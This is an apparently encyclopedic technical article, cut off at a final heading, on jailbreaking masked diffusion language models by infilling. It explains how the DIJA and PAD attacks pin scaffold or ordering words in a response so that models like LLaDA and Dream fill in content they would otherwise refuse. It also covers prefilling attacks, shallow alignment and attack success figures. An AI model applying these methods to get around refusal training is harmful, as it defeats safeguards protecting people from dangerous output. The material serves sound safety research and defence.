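# Masked-infilling jailbreaks of diffusion language models

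## How masked diffusion language models write text

A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, using context on both sides. Most language models in use are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right. Diffusion models can fill many positions in a single step, which makes them fast, and they can write the middle of a text whose ending already exists.

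The ability to fill in the middle of a text is useful, but it can also be used to get around safety training. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In 2025, researchers showed that a diffusion model that refuses a harmful request will often carry it out if someone fixes part of a compliant answer in place and leaves the model to fill in the gaps. This weakness comes from how these models normally learn and write.

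### Training

An autoregressive model builds the probability of a text $x$, $L$ tokens long, as a product:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

In an autoregressive language model, each token depends only on the tokens before it. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presented LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model without this restriction. LLaDA uses a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, but omits the causal mask that normally hides later tokens from earlier positions. The network is a denoiser that predicts the token at each masked position from all visible tokens on either side.

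Training repeats four steps over a very large body of text:

1. Sample a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol, independently, with probability $t$.
3. Have the denoiser predict the original token at every masked position at once.
4. Score the predictions with a cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the correct token shrinks, divide by $t$, and adjust the network.

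In symbols, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in S} -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

where $x$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}$ its masked copy and $S$ the set of masked positions. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over texts, masking rates and random choices of what to mask. The sum runs over masked positions only, so visible tokens add nothing to the loss. The factor $1/t$ evens out the masking rates. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about 10 tokens and a rate of 0.9 hides about 90, and without the weight the heavily masked copies would dominate. There is a theoretical reason for it too. Earlier work had proved that this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the quantity that autoregressive training minimizes directly, so driving it down raises a floor under the probability the model gives to real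 text.

Because $t$ ranges over the whole interval, the denoiser trains on texts from nearly blank to nearly complete, with gaps anywhere. Nie and colleagues point out that the loss is equivalent to an autoregressive model's loss averaged over every possible ordering of the tokens. They tested the effect on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o scored 82.7 when asked for the next line and 34.3 when asked for the preceding one. LLaDA scored 48.8 and 42.4, so it was much worse at giving the next line, but its score depended far less on direction.

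The denoiser does not need $t$ as an input. It works from the visible tokens alone, and its input does not record how those tokens got there.

To turn LLaDA into an assistant, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. They used the same loss but masked only the response.

### Decoding

To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts from a fully masked response whose length the user sets in advance. At each step, the denoiser predicts a token for every masked position, and the decoder keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again. This repeats until no masks remain. Commitment is the moment when a predicted token becomes permanent. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the update rule, under which a position changes only if it is still masked and the decoder selects it at that step.

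A schedule fixes how many predictions survive. The process runs from time 1 (all masked) to time 0 (none masked), and in moving from time $t$ to an earlier value $s$ the decoder sends a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions back to masks. Here is an invented run of eight tokens in four steps:

| Step | New predictions | Masked again | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
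| 1 | 8 | 6 | The □ □ the □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | The detective □ the □ and □ □ |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | The detective opened the □ and □ it |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | The detective opened the letter and read it |

Step 4 can also produce mismatched words. The denoiser predicts the last two words at the same time, so neither prediction depends on the other, and the result could be "opened the door and read it". Using more steps reduces such mismatches. On tests of mathematics and code, Nie and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the number of steps approached the number of tokens.

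In theory, the decoder should choose at random which predictions to keep. In practice, it usually uses low-confidence remasking, which keeps the new predictions that the denoiser gave the highest probability and masks the others again. Despite what the name may suggest, tokens kept in earlier steps are not remasked. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, switching from random to low-confidence remasking raised the score of the LLaDA base model (the version before fine-tuning) from 52.3 to 64.7.

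For the fine-tuned model, the same switch lowered the score from 72.0 to 12.9. Nie and colleagues had padded short training responses with end-of-text tokens, and low-confidence remasking filled the answers with these tokens. They raised the score to 73.8 by dividing the response into blocks, finishing each block before starting the next, and applying low-confidence remasking within each block. This method decodes the blocks from left to right but can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

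Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, built blocks into the model itself. Their decoder works on 32 tokens at a time and commits every prediction whose probability exceeds a threshold, set at 0.95. If too few predictions qualify, it commits a fixed number of the most probable ones. In LLaDA, blocks only set the decoding order and the denoiser still conditions on the whole response, whereas in LLaDA2.0 it conditions on the current block and earlier ones, so text in later blocks has no influence.

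Plain masked diffusion cannot change a token once it is committed. Some newer systems may relax this limit. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) covers iterative refinement and built-in error correction among the building blocks of recent open models.

### Infilling

Suppose a sentence begins "The detective opened the" and the next word is missing. From those words alone, *door*, *letter*, *drawer* and *window* are all plausible. *Letter* becomes much more likely if the gap is followed by "and read it", as does *door* if it is followed by "and stepped inside". An autoregressive model writes from left to right, so it must choose the word before the ending exists. A masked diffusion model takes the ending as part of its input, and it has been trained to fill gaps in text like this.

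Infilling means filling masked slots, which are runs of one or more masked positions, so that they fit the text before and after them. It needs no separate procedure. Instead of starting from a fully masked response, the user writes the known tokens into the response, leaves masks where text is missing, and runs the usual loop. Since the loop changes only masked positions, the user's tokens survive to the end. They are pinned tokens: someone other than the model has fixed them in the response, and decoding does not change them. (An attacker can pin tokens as easily as an editor can.)

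Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, present infilling as a strength of their diffusion model, available "without requiring specialized training", and note that a user can require the filled text to lead to an exact closing sentence. Infilling has clear commercial appeal, since an editor can replace one paragraph and keep its neighbours, and a programmer can ask for the body of a function to fit between existing lines.

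Structured output is perhaps the clearest case. Much software exchanges data in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. A library that wants a catalogue record for a crime novel can fix the braces, quotation marks and field names such as "title", "author" and "setting" in advance, and have the model fill in only the values. The field names cannot come out wrong, because the model never writes them. Inception, a company that sells diffusion models, advertises on its home page (*When Every Millisecond Matters*) output that keeps to "specific schemas and semantic constraints". *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending these models, also lists interactive infilling and structured content among the applications that flexible decoding supports.

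At least at the 8-billion-parameter size, diffusion's advantage in infilling lies more in speed and convenience than in quality. Nie and colleagues report that the LLaDA base model scored 73.8 on a version of the HumanEval programming test in which the model fills in the missing middle of a program, while Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B scored 73.3.

### The models

Research on masked-infilling jailbreaks has focused on a few openly available models, most of them small. One of these is LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the fine-tuned version of LLaDA. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes LLaDA as the first discrete diffusion alternative to autoregressive large language models, with accuracy comparable to LLaMA3 8B on 15 standard tasks.

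In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct further on 350,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same prompt. The original and the further-trained model therefore share an architecture and most of their training, so similar results on both are weaker evidence of a general pattern than similar results on two unrelated models.

Ye and colleagues made Dream 7B by starting from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and converting it to diffusion with 580 billion tokens of further training. The instruction-following version is Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. Bie and colleagues also converted an autoregressive model, Ling-mini-2.0, into the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0-mini, and made a 100-billion-parameter sibling, LLaDA2.0-flash. *MMaDA* (2025) introduced MMaDA, a single diffusion model for reasoning in text, understanding images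 and generating them.

By late 2026, newer models had superseded most of these. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA that beats both LLaDA and Dream on average. Google DeepMind showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. DiffusionGemma, part of Google's open-weight Gemma family, followed in July 2026. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes it as a conversion of the autoregressive Gemma 4 that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

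Inception's current commercial model is Mercury 3, released in October 2026. The company's announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, says the model is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1, generates 1,068 tokens per second, and outperforms the speed-oriented GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. Customers already use it for customer support, tutoring and web browsing. A result on an 8-billion-parameter research model from 2025 does not necessarily apply to a commercial system of this size.

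### What is known of their safety training

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with responses that decline them. To take a harmless example, a developer who wants a model never to reveal the murderer in a novel could collect many requests for the murderer's name, pair each with a polite refusal, and fine-tune on the pairs. For a masked diffusion model, the developer masks parts of each refusal and trains the denoiser to restore them, leaving the request unmasked.

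How much training of this kind the tested models received is mostly unknown. Jeung and colleagues, who wanted to add a defence during the original tuning, could not do so because the alignment pipelines of LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream are not public. The developers' own papers give only scraps:

- For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, Nie and colleagues name code, mathematics, instruction-following and structured data among the domains of their 4.5 million pairs. They mention no safety data, and they used no reinforcement learning.
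- For LLaDA-1.5, Zhu and colleagues report "a small portion of safety and other tasks". The categories they do quantify add up to about 98% of the 350,000 pairs, which leaves something like 7,000 pairs for safety and everything else.
- For Dream, Ye and colleagues drew 1.8 million pairs from two public collections, Tulu 3 and SmolLM 2, and give no figure for safety.
- For LLaDA2.0, Bie and colleagues write that they optimized the models for safety. They name no safety dataset among their 1.5 million preference pairs, and the tests they group under "Agent & Alignment" cover instruction-following, code and the use of software tools, not refusal.

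Fine-tuning nevertheless taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests from a standard benchmark, StrongREJECT, before and after fine-tuning, and used a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the responses. The LLaDA base model gave unsafe responses to 86.3% of the requests, and LLaDA-8B-Instruct to 1.3%. For Dream, the rate fell from 66.5% to 1.9%. The most likely explanation is that the instruction data contained refusals that the developers did not list as a separate category.

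The exact rate of harmful output depends on the test. In the evaluation by Jeung and colleagues, LLaDA-8B-Instruct produced harmful output for 14.6% of requests without an attack, and Dream did so for 0.2%. Both sets of figures are for models that received a request and started from a fully masked response.

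## What a masked-infilling jailbreak is

A masked-infilling jailbreak uses ordinary infilling to get an answer that the model would decline to write from scratch. It has three parts:

- a request that the model would refuse if it started from a fully masked response
- a scaffold, which is a partly written response containing pinned tokens
- one or more masked slots in the scaffold, which the model fills using the request and the pinned tokens on both sides

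The attack succeeds if the finished response contains content the model would otherwise have refused to provide. The attacker changes only what the response contains when decoding starts, without retraining the model or changing how it decodes.

### The definition as a formula

Let $q$ be the request, $x_P$ the pinned tokens, and $x_M$ the tokens that will go into the masked positions. In ordinary decoding, the model produces a whole response $x$ from the distribution $p_\theta(x \mid q)$. Under attack, it produces only the missing part:

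$$x_M \sim p_\theta(x_M \mid q, x_P)$$

The definition of conditional probability shows what this changes:

$$p_\theta(x_M \mid q, x_P) = \frac{p_\theta(x_M, x_P \mid q)}{p_\theta(x_P \mid q)}$$

Suppose a model refuses to name the murderer in a novel 999 times out of 1,000, and the one other response fits the scaffold "The murderer is the □". The scaffold then has a probability of 0.001. If "doctor" fills the blank in nine-tenths of the responses that fit the scaffold, the full sentence has a probability of 0.0009, and the conditional probability of "doctor" given the scaffold is 0.0009 / 0.001 = 0.9. Refusal training made the scaffold very unlikely, but its low probability no longer matters once the attacker has written it.

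A real decoder only approximates this formula, because its output also depends on the order in which it fills the slots.

### A worked example

Take again the model trained not to reveal the murderer in a novel. An attacker asks for the murderer's name but replaces the blank response with this scaffold:

> The murderer is the □. The motive was □, and the weapon was the □.

To keep the example short, each slot holds one token and the decoder commits one token per step. It always commits the prediction with the highest probability. The probabilities below are invented.

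| Step | Murderer | Motive | Weapon | Token committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor, 0.59 | blackmail, 0.55 | syringe, 0.60 | syringe |
| 2 | doctor, 0.95 | blackmail, 0.86 | – | doctor |
| 3 | – | blackmail, 0.90 | – | blackmail |

The decoder commits the weapon first, although it comes last in the text. "Syringe" then raises the probability of "doctor" in an earlier slot from 0.59 to 0.95. After three steps the response contains the murderer, the motive and the weapon. The attacker did not need to know any of them, because the scaffold was only the outline of an answer.

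### Why the slots are not independent

One of the two original attacks comes from Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Behind the Mask*. They write the output distribution as a product:

$$P_\phi(y \mid p) = \prod_{t \in M} P_\phi(y_t \mid p_{\setminus t}) \cdot \prod_{t \notin M} \delta(y_t = p_t)$$

Here $p$ is the request and scaffold together, $p_{\setminus t}$ is the same text without position $t$, $y$ is the completed text, $M$ is the set of masked positions and $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. The $\delta$ terms equal 1 if a pinned token is unchanged and 0 otherwise, so they keep the scaffold in place. The other terms give each masked position its own probability, regardless of which tokens fill the other masked positions.

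The product formula is correct within a single step, where the denoiser predicts every masked position from the same visible text, but not across several steps, because each committed token becomes part of the input to the next step. Suppose the only other suspect is the gardener, with a probability of 0.41 at step 1. The formula gives "gardener" and "syringe" a joint probability of 0.41 × 0.60, or about 25%. If the decoder samples "syringe" first, the probability of "gardener" at the next step is 0.05, so the joint probability is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%.

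Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, write decoding as a chain of steps, which captures this dependence. In simplified notation:

$$p(r_T \mid q, r_0) = \sum_{r_1, \dots, r_{T-1}} \prod_{k=1}^{T} p(r_k \mid q, r_{k-1})$$

where $r_k$ is the partly filled response after step $k$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the sum covers every route from the starting text to the final one. In ordinary decoding, $r_0$ is fully masked. In a masked-infilling jailbreak, $r_0$ is the scaffold, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

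Wen and colleagues argue that the weakness arises because parallel decoding gives the model no opportunity to intervene as harmful text appears. This is true of tokens that the model predicts in the same step. Between steps, however, the denoiser receives all the tokens committed so far, so a model could in principle react to a harmful phrase in one slot by changing what it writes in the next.

### DIJA and PAD

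Two groups published attacks of this kind in July 2025. Wen and colleagues call theirs DIJA, for diffusion-based LLM jailbreak attack. It places the harmful request first, followed by masked slots interleaved with short pieces of connecting text. A second language model writes the connecting text to suit each request, and the model under attack fills in the masks. In a sample of 400 of these inputs, masks made up an average of 62% of the tokens, with a range of 15% to 79%.

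DIJA states the harmful request openly, whereas many older jailbreaks reword it, split it into innocent-looking pieces or wrap it in a role-play. The attacker could ask who the murderer is in exactly the words that normally produce a refusal, then add a scaffold like the one in the worked example.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced the other attack, PAD (parallel decoding jailbreak), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*. PAD pins only neutral sequence words, which number or order the parts of an answer, and spaces them evenly through an otherwise masked response. These words don't depend on the topic, so the same ones work for any request. In the murder-mystery case, they would divide the response into stages without mentioning a murderer, so the model would have to write the whole sentence that names the doctor.

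Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that each pinned word makes a structured, cooperative answer more likely in the positions around it, and that pinned words spread across the response reinforce one another.

### Which came first

Wen and colleagues posted their paper on 15 July 2025 and call it the "first investigation" into the safety of diffusion language models. Zhang and colleagues posted theirs on 25 July and say it is the first to show that these models are vulnerable to jailbreaks.

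DIJA was public ten days earlier, but Zhang and colleagues' paper reached a conference first. It is listed for NeurIPS 2025, while Wen and colleagues published theirs in the proceedings of ICLR 2026. Neither paper cites the other, although Wen and colleagues revised theirs in February 2026. The two groups probably reached the idea independently.

A third claim comes from *Where to Start Alignment?*, an AAAI paper by Xie, Song and Luo, which says it presents the "first analysis" of how safe diffusion language models are.

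### Hard cases

The pinned text can be harmful, but the definition does not require it to be. Jeung and colleagues tested models on harmful responses with only one sentence masked. An attacker who can write the rest of such a response already knows most of the harmful content, so a fair test should count only what the model adds.

PAD is at the other extreme, since the model generates everything harmful in the response. Its pinned words make refusal less likely but don't rule it out, because a model could still decline in numbered points.

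Wen and colleagues tested how much the wording of the pinned text matters. They attacked LLaDA-8B-Instruct with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which a judge counts the response as harmful compliance. Here the judge was HarmBench's own classifier.

| Version of DIJA | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 55.5% |
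| The same neutral ordering words for every request | 54.8% |
| Connecting text removed, leaving one unbroken run of masks | 16.8% |
| Masks removed, connecting text kept | 14.0% |

Tailoring the text to each request made almost no difference. With fixed ordering words, DIJA has nearly the same structure as PAD. Without connecting text, DIJA is essentially ordinary decoding, and its result is close to the 17.7% that Wen and colleagues measured for plain requests. On this model, the attack needed both pinned tokens and masked slots, but the pinned tokens could be generic.

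It also matters whether the masks are in the user's message or the assistant's response. Wen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the attack assumes the user can edit the assistant's side of the conversation, although they call the request and scaffold together a "prompt", which could suggest that the masks belong to the user's message. When the blanks are in the response, the form is already part of the model's answer. If a user instead types the form into a message, the response still starts fully masked, and the model can decline to complete the form. The boundary between message and response is harder to see when someone runs an open model on their own computer, because they supply both as one sequence of tokens.

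A legitimate request can have the same format as an attack. For example, a library's catalogue record for a crime novel, with its pinned field names, looks much like a DIJA scaffold. But if the fields are title, author and setting, it is not a jailbreak, because the model would readily provide all three.

Now suppose the librarian adds a field called "murderer". The model would still accept the typed request to catalogue a book, but completing the form now requires the one thing the model should withhold. The definition therefore has to cover the content needed to fill the slots as well as what the user typed. By that standard the catalogue record is a jailbreak, even if the librarian means no harm. A filter therefore cannot recognize an attack from the arrangement of masks and text alone.

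Finally, a model that would have complied anyway has no refusal to bypass. Zhang and colleagues' tests of PAD included two base models and MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, a fine-tuned version of MMaDA that complied with 48% of harmful requests without an attack. PAD's effect on a model is therefore better measured by how much it increases compliance over plain requests than by the total compliance rate.

### Related attacks

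Prompt-only attacks change the user's message and leave the model to write the entire response. Attacks on intermediate decoding states change the partly filled response, or the probabilities used to fill it, during decoding.

Researchers disagree on how to classify DIJA and PAD. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that PAD manipulates intermediate logits, the raw scores that the denoiser converts into probabilities. But in Zhang and colleagues' own account of PAD, the attacker places words in the masked response before decoding begins. The confusion may come from an equation in their paper that multiplies the predicted probabilities near each pinned word. The equation describes the effect of those words, not an extra intervention.

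Yamabe and Sakuma, who developed an attack that inserts tokens partway through decoding, also describe DIJA and PAD as intervening in the denoising process. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) puts all three attacks in one category, "generation-flow" access.

Jeung and colleagues point out that DIJA resembles an attack that begins after several decoding steps. These attacks belong together because the denoiser works from the visible text alone, so the same text gives the same predictions whether the attacker pinned the words at the start or inserted them midway through decoding. However, DIJA and PAD require control over the starting text of the response, while an attack that begins midway requires control over the decoding loop.

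## How infilling generalizes the prefilling attack

Masked-infilling jailbreaks extend the prefilling attack, an older attack on autoregressive models in which the attacker writes the first words of the response and lets the model continue. For example, a model that protects the ending of a novel might normally refuse to reveal the murderer. If the attacker starts the response with "The murderer is the", the most natural next word is "doctor".

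Formally, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens and the model samples the rest:

$$x^{k+1}, \dots, x^L \sim p_\theta(x^{k+1}, \dots, x^L \mid q, x^1, \dots, x^k)$$

where $q$ is the request and $L$ the length of the response. The attack leaves the model's weights alone and costs almost no computation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can carry it out.

*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (2023) gave an early demonstration of the prefilling attack on Llama-2 and Vicuna, two families of open chat models. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, response openings that a second model wrote for each request succeeded 3.3 times as often as a stock phrase of agreement.

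### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the usual explanation for the attack's success in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, a condition they call shallow alignment.

On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answer with a refusal phrase cut that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed by making a few opening words more likely while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

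To see whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token along harmful answers $y$:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid q, y^1, \dots, y^{k-1}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q, y^1, \dots, y^{k-1})\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_k$ measures how much the aligned and base models' predictions for token $k$ differ. For both Llama and Gemma models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts much the same words as the base model. Prefilling more of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate against the aligned models from near zero to over 50%.

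Ordinary training does little to correct this. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example responses, and it would be unnatural to write one that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it generates itself. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one.

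Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. After the first words of a refusal, the base model already gives the following words a high probability, so training on them has little left to change. Their proof uses a bound on how strongly the predictions at position $t$ respond to changes in the network's raw scores:

$$\|A_t\|_F^2 \le 1 - p_t^2$$

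$A_t$ is the matrix of those responses, $\|A_t\|_F$ is its overall size, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. If $p_t$ is 0.99, the bound is about 0.02, and a training update barely moves the prediction. But in measurements on two Llama base models, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, where the bound is 0.75 and rules out very little. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable. Their theorem is best read as an idealized account of a tendency that Qi and colleagues had measured.

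Researchers still treat shallow alignment as the norm. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence paper from October, assumes it and tries to make use of it. The method still intervenes early in the response, but it replaces the fragile refusal phrase with an explicit safety decision that controls the rest.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models remain highly vulnerable to prefilling. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 models from six providers, using five versions of each kind, for 115 attempts per request. They counted an attempt as successful only if two judge models both rated the response as seriously helpful to the harmful purpose. On nearly every model, at least one attempt succeeded for close to 100% of the 179 clearly harmful requests. The most resistant of the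 large recent models, Qwen3-Next Thinking, complied with 75%.

Because 115 attempts per request could produce some successes by repetition alone, Struppek and colleagues also sent each plain request 115 times. Without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 complied at least once with 83% of the requests, so prefilling accounts for only a small part of its total success rate. In a stricter test, they used only the most effective kind of opening for each model. The success rate then exceeded 90% on four of the six large models in the main comparison, but was 74% on GLM-4.7 and about 32% on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

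Struppek and colleagues found similar attack success rates across model sizes in most families, and in one family the larger models did worse. The 2023 experiments, by contrast, had found that larger versions of Llama-2 resisted better. Reasoning helped in some cases. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, complied with only 25% of requests when the attacker put the opening in its reasoning. It complied with at least 99% when the attacker left the reasoning blank and put the opening in the final answer.

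### From an opening to any subset

Infilling lets an attacker pin any subset of a masked diffusion model's response, including the unbroken opening that prefilling pins. In the formula for a masked-infilling jailbreak, $p_\theta(x_M \mid q, x_P)$, prefilling is the special case in which the pinned tokens $x_P$ occupy positions 1 to $k$ and the masked tokens $x_M$ occupy all the rest.

A 12-token response is short enough to count them. Each position is either pinned or masked, which gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ patterns. One of these has no masks, so 4,095 leave the model something to fill. Only 12 of the 4,095 are openings, with 0 to 11 pinned tokens followed by nothing but masks. (The opening of 0 tokens is the fully masked response from which ordinary decoding starts.)

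| Pinned (■) and masked (□) positions | Is it an opening? |
|---|---|
| □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | Yes, of 0 tokens |
| ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | Yes, of 4 tokens |
| □ □ □ □ □ □ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ | No |
| ■ □ □ ■ □ □ ■ □ □ ■ □ □ | No |

A response of $L$ tokens has $2^L - 1$ non-empty sets of positions that an attacker could fix, and only $L$ of these sets are openings. At 128 tokens, a common length in experiments on these models, that is 128 out of roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

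These figures measure the size of the space, not the level of risk. They count arrangements without regard to wording, and most arrangements would be useless to an attacker. For example, a scaffold that pins one comma in the middle of a response is unlikely to reveal the murderer. But because developers cannot test every arrangement, they may miss one that works, and an attacker needs only one.

### Text after the gap

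In each of the other 4,083 patterns, at least one pinned token stands after a gap, which prefilling does not allow.

Suppose a single slot $m$ has pinned text $a$ before it and pinned text $b$ after it. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(m \mid q, a, b) \propto p(m \mid q, a)\; p(b \mid q, a, m)$$

The first factor is the probability of the word given the request and the opening, and it is the only one a prefilled autoregressive model uses. The second is the probability that the later text would follow if that word filled the slot.

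Take the opening "The", and suppose the model has only two ways to continue. "Answer" begins a polite refusal ("The answer would spoil the book") and has a probability of 0.98. "Doctor" has a probability of 0.02. An attacker who pins only the opening will almost always get the refusal. Now the attacker also pins "killed the colonel" after the slot:

| Word in the slot | Probability from the opening | Probability of "killed the colonel" next | Product | Probability in the slot |
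|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 1% |
| doctor | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 99% |

The numbers are invented, and a real denoiser predicts the word directly instead of multiplying two factors, but it learned from texts in which this relation holds. The opening is harmless and leads to a refusal on its own, but given the later words, little except a name fits.

Fixing later text in advance also makes it harder for a model to refuse partway through an answer. After a compliant opening, an autoregressive model can still stop and refuse for the rest of its response. If an attacker has fixed later parts of a diffusion model's answer, a refusal in one gap leaves those parts in place, and the model still has to fill the gaps around them.

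### Two experiments on position

Text after a gap may steer a response. To test how far its influence reaches, two groups pinned a short phrase at different positions, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Xie and colleagues pinned a phrase at token 1, 40, 80, 120 or 160 in LLaDA-8B-Instruct's responses to 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The attack was more successful when the phrase came later. With the phrase at token 1, the model often began by agreeing but quickly returned to a refusal. With the phrase in the middle, it might begin with a refusal, then drop it and produce text that fitted the phrase.

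Wang and colleagues placed a fixed compliance phrase at different positions in a 128-token response. They also ran the reverse test, using a fixed refusal phrase in base models that normally comply. The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that received an unsafe response.

| Model | Pinned phrase | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
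| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Compliance | 1.29 | 93.93 | 71.88 | 51.12 | 38.34 | 29.71 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | Compliance | 1.92 | 74.12 | 31.63 | 20.45 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | Refusal | 86.26 | 7.67 | 16.61 | 35.14 | 35.46 | 41.85 |
| Dream-v0-Base-7B | Refusal | 66.45 | 10.86 | 24.60 | 35.78 | 48.56 | 60.38 |

In all four rows, the phrase had the most effect at the start and much less at the three-quarter mark. Both groups tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement.

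The wording of the phrases is the most obvious possible explanation. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position. Xie and colleagues used phrases of agreement at token 1 and phrases that continue a procedure at the other four positions, so their comparison between the start and the middle changes both position and wording.

There is some evidence that this matters. Yamabe and Sakuma pinned single words in the middle of a LLaDA response and measured how much probability the model still gave to stock refusals. Words that mark a stage in a sequence generally lowered that probability more than plain words of agreement did. The test used only one request, and a few unrelated nouns also lowered the probability, so the result is suggestive at most. In autoregressive models, Struppek and colleagues found that generic agreement succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, while agreement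 that named the topic succeeded 47.1% of the time.

The phrase that Wang and colleagues used expressed agreement and announced a list of steps. That could explain why it was so effective at token 1, where the phrases of Xie and colleagues often led back to a refusal, and why it weakened later. The list has to follow the phrase that announces it, and at token 96 of 128 there is room for only a couple of sentences. A phrase that continues a procedure implies that earlier steps come before it, so it affects the gaps on both sides. In the novel, "Here is the solution" can follow a refusal without contradiction, but "Next, the murderer hid the weapon" needs an account of the murder before it.

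Wording cannot be the whole explanation, though. Xie and colleagues drew the phrases for tokens 40 to 160 from the same set, so a rise between those positions must have another cause, possibly response length. A response with a phrase at token 160 is longer than the response in the other experiment, and a phrase at token 40 has at least 120 tokens after it.

The judges also differed. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score practical harm from 1 to 5 and counted only scores above 3, so a response that agreed but gave nothing useful would fail. Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, which labels a response safe or unsafe but does not grade its usefulness. If it flagged some responses that agreed but gave little of use, that would inflate the figures for early positions in particular. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, Llama-Guard-3 gave somewhat lower rates than two human raters. This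 is some evidence against inflation, but the test did not vary the position of a phrase.

The choice of requests is a less likely cause. Each group used the same requests at every position, so an easier set would raise all the rates together and would not normally reverse the trend.

The results suggest that no single part of the response is always the most sensitive, and that the effect of position depends on what the pinned text says and how much room surrounds it. In both experiments, a phrase well past the start could overturn a refusal, which is the most important finding for infilling. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, even the least effective position that Wang and colleagues tested raised the unsafe rate from 1.29% to 29.71%. Late text had much less effect on Dream, which began as an autoregressive model and may have kept some of that model's dependence on how a response begins.

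Xie and colleagues also concluded that the middle of a response is hard for attackers to reach. They optimized text in the user's message to make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase, and succeeded for 33% of requests at the first token but only 2% at the thirtieth. They attribute this to decoding order, because the average position of newly committed tokens moved almost steadily from left to right. This is a reasonable basis for their defence, MOSA, against attackers who control only the user's message. The reasoning does not extend to DIJA or PAD, where the attacker writes directly in the middle of the response, and Yamabe and Sakuma found that MOSA only partly protected LLaDA against these attacks.

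### Tokens that appear during decoding

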